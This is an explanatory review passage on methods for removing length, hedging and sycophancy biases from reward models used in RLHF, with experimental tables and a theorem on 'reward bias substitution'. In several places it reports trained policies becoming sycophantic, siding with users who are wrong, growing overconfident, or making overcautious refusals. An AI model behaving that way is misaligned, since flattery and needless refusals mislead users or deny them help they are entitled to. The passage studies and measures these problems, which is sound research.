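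The same method almost eliminated the penalty for hedging. Afterwards, hedging a correct answer lowered no reward model's accuracy by more than 2 points. Removing directions for stated confidence at full strength raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

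### Why this failed for agreement with the user

To find a direction for agreement, Fein and colleagues compared answers that accepted the user's suggestion with answers that rejected it. With this direction removed, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions less often on BigBench questions it could answer without help (16.0%, down from 36.5%). But it also accepted correct suggestions less often on questions it had got wrong (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On GSM8K, removing the direction made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accept correct ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

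The formula explains the first result. With a linear scoring layer, removing $p$ changes a response's reward by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(p^\top w)$, where $w$ is the layer's weights. Two responses with the same $p^\top h$ therefore lose the same amount of reward. The features don't cleanly separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong, so the correction penalises both. A useful correction must depend on whether the user is right, which the reward model has to infer from the question. Length bias is easier to correct because verbosity can be identified without knowing whether the answer is correct.

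### Fixing internal units at a typical value

Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the network. Their method, CIRM, targets five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they find the internal units whose activity correlates most strongly with it, positively or negatively, in 500 RewardBench examples. When the reward model scores a new response, they replace each of those units' activity with its median value. They aim to estimate what the reward would be if the responses were the same in these five respects.

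They changed 1.7% of the units in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX. Most of the units related to these features were in early layers, which suggests that the reward models detect the features before processing much of the meaning. Like the feature directions, though, the units are selected by correlation and may also carry useful information.

The team compared CIRM with a fixed length penalty and with the calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.

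| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 86.7 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| With length penalty | 89.7 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| With calibration | 90.1 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| With CIRM | 86.8 | 89.0 | 49.0 |
| GRM | 89.0 | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| With length penalty | 89.1 | 84.0 | 51.3 |
| With calibration | 88.7 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| With CIRM | 89.1 | 86.2 | 47.6 |

Calibration reversed FsfairX's preference for elaborate style, moving the gap between easy and hard accuracy from 39 points in favour of that style to 20 points against it. The RewardBench score does not reveal this reversal, since it rose by more than 3 points. CIRM avoids such trade-offs, as Shinoda and colleagues claim, but mainly because it changes so little. With CIRM, FsfairX's accuracy on hard comparisons even fell slightly.

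They also used the corrected reward models to label DPO pairs. With FsfairX's uncorrected labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and an unadjusted one of 49.7%. CIRM raised these to 39.5% and 51.2%. Calibration raised the adjusted rate further, to 43.1%, but lowered the unadjusted one to 47.1%. It's unclear why CIRM helped, because the chosen response was longer in 63% of FsfairX's pairs both with and without it. The gains may come from some other effect of CIRM, or from chance differences between training runs.

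### Choosing corrections for each dataset

BiasReducer covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It first trains a small network to detect each attribute in the reward model's features, using simple text measures such as word counts and, for most attributes, rewritten responses. It then finds the direction $C_a$ in which the features change along with the detected attribute $a$, and reduces the scoring layer's weight in that direction:

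$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

If the scoring layer is linear, λ equals α, and $C_a$ points along $p$, this edit has the same effect on the reward as Fein and colleagues' formula. BiasReducer finds the direction and sets the strength differently. It picks the λ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. The same edit would also work on ArmoRM's attribute heads because they are linear, but all five reward models in the study output a single score.

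For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the seven edits by how strongly the reward varies with each attribute and how much each edit would change the rewards. It then applies the top few. This step uses the dataset's responses but not people's preferences.

Arena-StyleConflict, the test set built for this study, contains 1,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, none of them rewritten. In each pair, the person voting preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown.

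| Average accuracy over five reward models | Original | RRM | Counterfactual pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

Arena-StyleConflict uses real human choices, but a high score on it can be misleading because the shorter response is always the right answer. A reward model that always preferred the shorter response would score 100%, and one that chose at random would score 50%. BiasReducer's average of 50.8% could mean that it removed the bias and had little other basis for ranking the responses. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against an edit that only adds noise or reverses the bias. A matching set of pairs in which people preferred the longer response would test this directly.

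The results with trained policies are more convincing. The researchers trained two policies with GRPO, one with the original Mistral-7B reward model and one with the edited version, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged their responses.

| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Trained with original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
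| Trained with edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Trained with original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Trained with edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the edited reward model, the policies produced shorter, less sycophantic responses with no loss of judged quality. This is consistent with Fein and colleagues' failure with agreement, because the sycophancy score doesn't measure whether the policies also became less willing to agree with users who were right.

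### How the methods compare

| Method | Data needed | Biases treated | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | Existing preference pairs | Length | PPO policy |
| Counterfactual pairs | Preference pairs and rewritten responses | Any that a model can rewrite | Fixed pairs, in the comparison above |
| ODIN | Existing preference pairs | Length | PPO and ReMax policies |
| Adaptive length weight | Existing preference pairs | Length | PPO policy |
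| Calibration | Scored responses, no labels | One at a time, mainly length | DPO policies |
| Removing a direction | Pairs of answers with and without the feature | Length, hedging, position | Best-of-64 |
| CIRM | 500 preference pairs | Five | DPO policies |
| BiasReducer | About 67,000 preference pairs and rewritten responses | Seven | Best-of-n and GRPO policies |

The first four methods require retraining the reward model. Calibration is the easiest method to apply for a developer who has a finished reward model but no labels, though its result on RM-Bench is a good reason to check for overcorrection. Removing a direction needs only a few hundred contrasting answers and did less damage in these tests, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it. BiasReducer has the broadest results, but it needs the most preparation, and none of the studies described here tested it independently.

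Testing a correction on a trained policy is not enough if researchers measure only the feature they set out to correct, because the bias may have moved to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved.

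## Why removing one bias can strengthen another

A reward model usually has several biases, and the features it overrates or underrates tend to occur together. Hedging makes a response longer, for example, so penalizing length also penalizes hedging. A developer who corrects a length bias this way may produce a policy that sounds overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and argue that the usual tests of a correction can't detect it. They cite a precedent from image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

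### Fixed test responses and the policy's own responses

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, such as the pairs in RewardBench. But during training, the reward model scores the policy's responses, which change as the policy learns. A correction can remove the correlation between reward and length on the fixed set but not on the policy's responses.

Training makes the starting policy's high-reward responses more common, along with any other features those responses have. If the policy's longer responses hedge more, rewarding length also increases hedging. Removing that reward makes hedging less common, even if the reward model scores hedging exactly as before.

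### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies trained from the same starting point, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. They classify the correction by how it changes true quality and the average level of every spurious feature except the one it targets.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
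| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Some of these labels don't match ordinary usage. A correction that makes responses shorter without changing their quality counts as "no effect", although it may be what the developer wanted. A change in another bias counts as a side effect in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would not count as a plain success.

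The classification also uses only averages. If half of a policy's responses became more confident and the other half less so, the average could stay the same and hide both changes. In practice no average stays exactly the same, so researchers have to decide how small a change to ignore.

### Why a fixed test can't separate them

According to the main theorem, no score calculated from a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the test responses, the reward model and the correction the same, and changes only the starting policy.

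Suppose every response has three features: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The features are uncorrelated on the test responses, and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality. The test scores then don't depend on which policy the developer later trains.

In the starting policy's responses, the features follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and length may be correlated with the other two. If ρ is a correlation and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

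$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

If the policy's longer responses were better, rewarding length had been raising quality, and the correction takes that gain away. If they were worse, the correction helps. These are the proof's four starting policies, with β at 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
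|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.1. In the substitution case, confidence falls, although the word "substitution" suggests it would rise. But the proof also works when the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, for example because longer responses hedge more. Confidence then rises by 0.5 while quality falls.

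The theorem rules out a guarantee from fixed tests, but they can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. The proof also depends on the test responses not coming from the starting policy. If they did, a developer could weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate how the trained policy would behave. This estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that are rare in the sample.

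Ranking accuracy also stays the same when the rewards are rescaled, but rescaling affects training in the same way as changing the KL penalty. Corrections usually change the scale. Subtracting a feature can even increase the variance of the rewards if that feature had been cancelling out others, as in one of the paper's examples, where the variance rises from 1.25 to 2.

The result can depend on which test responses the developer used to estimate the bias. Suppose reward falls with length among short responses and rises with length among long ones. A straight line fitted to the short responses slopes down and one fitted to the long responses slopes up, so the two lines give opposite corrections when subtracted from the reward. In a simulation of this kind, the correction raised true quality by 0.14 with one set of test responses and lowered it by 0.10 with another.

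### What would be enough

A second theorem is that a tester can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the other spurious features on responses from both trained policies. This follows almost directly, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, the theorem specifies what a study of a correction should report.

Both measurements are difficult. True quality is what the reward model was supposed to estimate, so researchers need a proxy for it, such as accuracy on factual questions or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. No list of features is complete either, so a study that tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can rule out substitution among those three but would miss an increase in bold text.

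Lamparth and colleagues recommend several tests for anyone proposing a correction:

- Use the original and corrected rewards for best-of-n or a short training run, then compare the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses.
- Repeat this with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Report correlations within prompts as well as pooled ones, and the spread of the rewards before and after the correction.
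- Estimate the correction on at least two sets of responses, such as one labelled by people and one by a language model.
- If quality doesn't improve, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the targeted feature probably carried useful information.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

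To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies at each value of λ from different random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps and capped responses at 256 tokens.

After training, they asked each policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which have short factual answers, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from the policy's actual accuracy. The confidence ranking score is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated probability than an incorrect one, so a score of 0.5 means the probabilities don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

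| Average over four seeds | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranking score | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

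Training without a penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the later changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer, didn't change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, with confidence taking over from length. The mechanism is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model strongly penalises hedging. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and most of that increase (0.15 of 0.19) came from more wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to this policy's more confident responses, or whether the rise in confidence was related to the fall in accuracy.

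The stronger penalty also cut responses well below their original length, which was more than removing the length bias required. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 brought length back to about its starting level. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, although the researchers note that four seeds may be too few to detect a modest effect. Clear harm appeared only with the stronger penalty, and even there accuracy was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

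This evidence also comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The closest independent evidence is a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, who trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO with a length penalty. The policies still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which a length penalty doesn't address. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

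### A correction that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts a fitted curve of reward against length. They had five reward models each choose the best of 64 responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward, but not the average correlation within prompts. The table shows each reward model's within-prompt correlations. The win rate compares responses chosen with and without the calibration, adjusted for length, so 50% means no difference.

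| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 | 0.074 |

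All four newer models ended up favouring shorter responses on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K, probably because the curve also reflects differences between prompts. Open-ended requests may get responses that are both longer and higher-scoring, which would make the curve too steep. Hard mathematics problems may get long solutions with low scores, which would make it slope the wrong way.

The effects on the chosen responses were mostly small. The win rate fell significantly for two reward models and rose significantly for two others. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy in choosing a correct solution fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Since the researchers didn't measure any other features, they can't say whether the losses come from substitution or overcorrection. They also used one standard calibration strength instead of tuning it for each reward model.

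In the same test, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tried their own method, which removes a direction from the features. It raised the AlpacaEval win rate to between 51.5% and 54.4% for four reward models but lowered it to 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, worse than any result from the calibration.

### Shorter replies that take the user's side

Length may also be linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model decided which replies endorsed the poster's behaviour. Those replies were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0).

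A length penalty could therefore favour replies that side with the user, perhaps because explaining what someone did wrong takes more words. But the link is only a correlation, and it was absent when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same posts. Two of the eight models also didn't show the pattern in their raw averages. Lamparth and colleagues cite other research that found the opposite link, where policies trained to exploit a preference for verbosity also became more sycophantic. The direction of a side effect may therefore be hard to predict without training a policy.

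### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods, and the evidence for them fell short for different reasons. Five methods, including the two that the reviewers re-tested, reduced quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved the responses of a trained policy or of best-of-n, but the studies didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. For the remaining thirteen, the studies either didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality or didn't separate it from other changes. None of the 30 studies measured the resulting policy's confidence.

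Lamparth and colleagues set a demanding standard, and a correction that falls short of it hasn't necessarily failed. Many developers would use a correction that improved the trained policy's responses, even if it had a small side effect. But their measure of quality may not detect the harm, as happened with MMLU in the GRPO experiment.

Correcting several biases together reduces the number of other features a reward model could rely on instead, but doesn't remove the problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) criticises earlier methods for targeting one bias or assuming simple linear correlations, and proposes a broader correction. Lamparth and colleagues consider its outcome undetermined because its results don't separate the removal of bias from general improvement. *BiasReducer*, which is not in the survey, comes closer to the recommended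 tests. Its GRPO experiment measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy, although the method was designed to correct the last two.

### Subtracting verbosity from attribute scores

ArmoRM is one of the thirteen undetermined cases. Lamparth and colleagues treat its verbosity subtraction as a single-feature correction that uses a predicted verbosity rating instead of length. The ArmoRM paper reports a RewardBench test of the result but no policy training. Meng and colleagues later trained policies on ArmoRM's labels, but they didn't compare those labels with ones from a version without the subtraction.

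The GRPO result suggests that penalizing verbosity could also discourage caution. Suppose a plain answer and a cautious one both score 0.70 before the penalty, with verbosity scores of 0.30 and 0.40. Subtracting 0.2 times the verbosity score lowers their totals to 0.64 and 0.62. If the starting policy wrote both equally often and β is 0.02, the optimal policy would write the plain answer 2.7 times as often as the cautious one. It is unknown whether ArmoRM's penalty has this effect, since its other heads might reward caution enough to offset it.

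Multiple heads could also make side effects easier to notice. A developer could train one policy with the verbosity penalty and another without it, then compare their responses on all nineteen attributes. This is an inference from how ArmoRM works, and none of the studies described here has tested it.

ArmoRM has no heads for some of the most likely side effects, such as changes in confidence or agreement with the user, so its heads would be an incomplete check. Both policies would also have trained against those heads, so the comparison would need measures from outside ArmoRM, such as accuracy on factual questions and direct tests of confidence and sycophancy.
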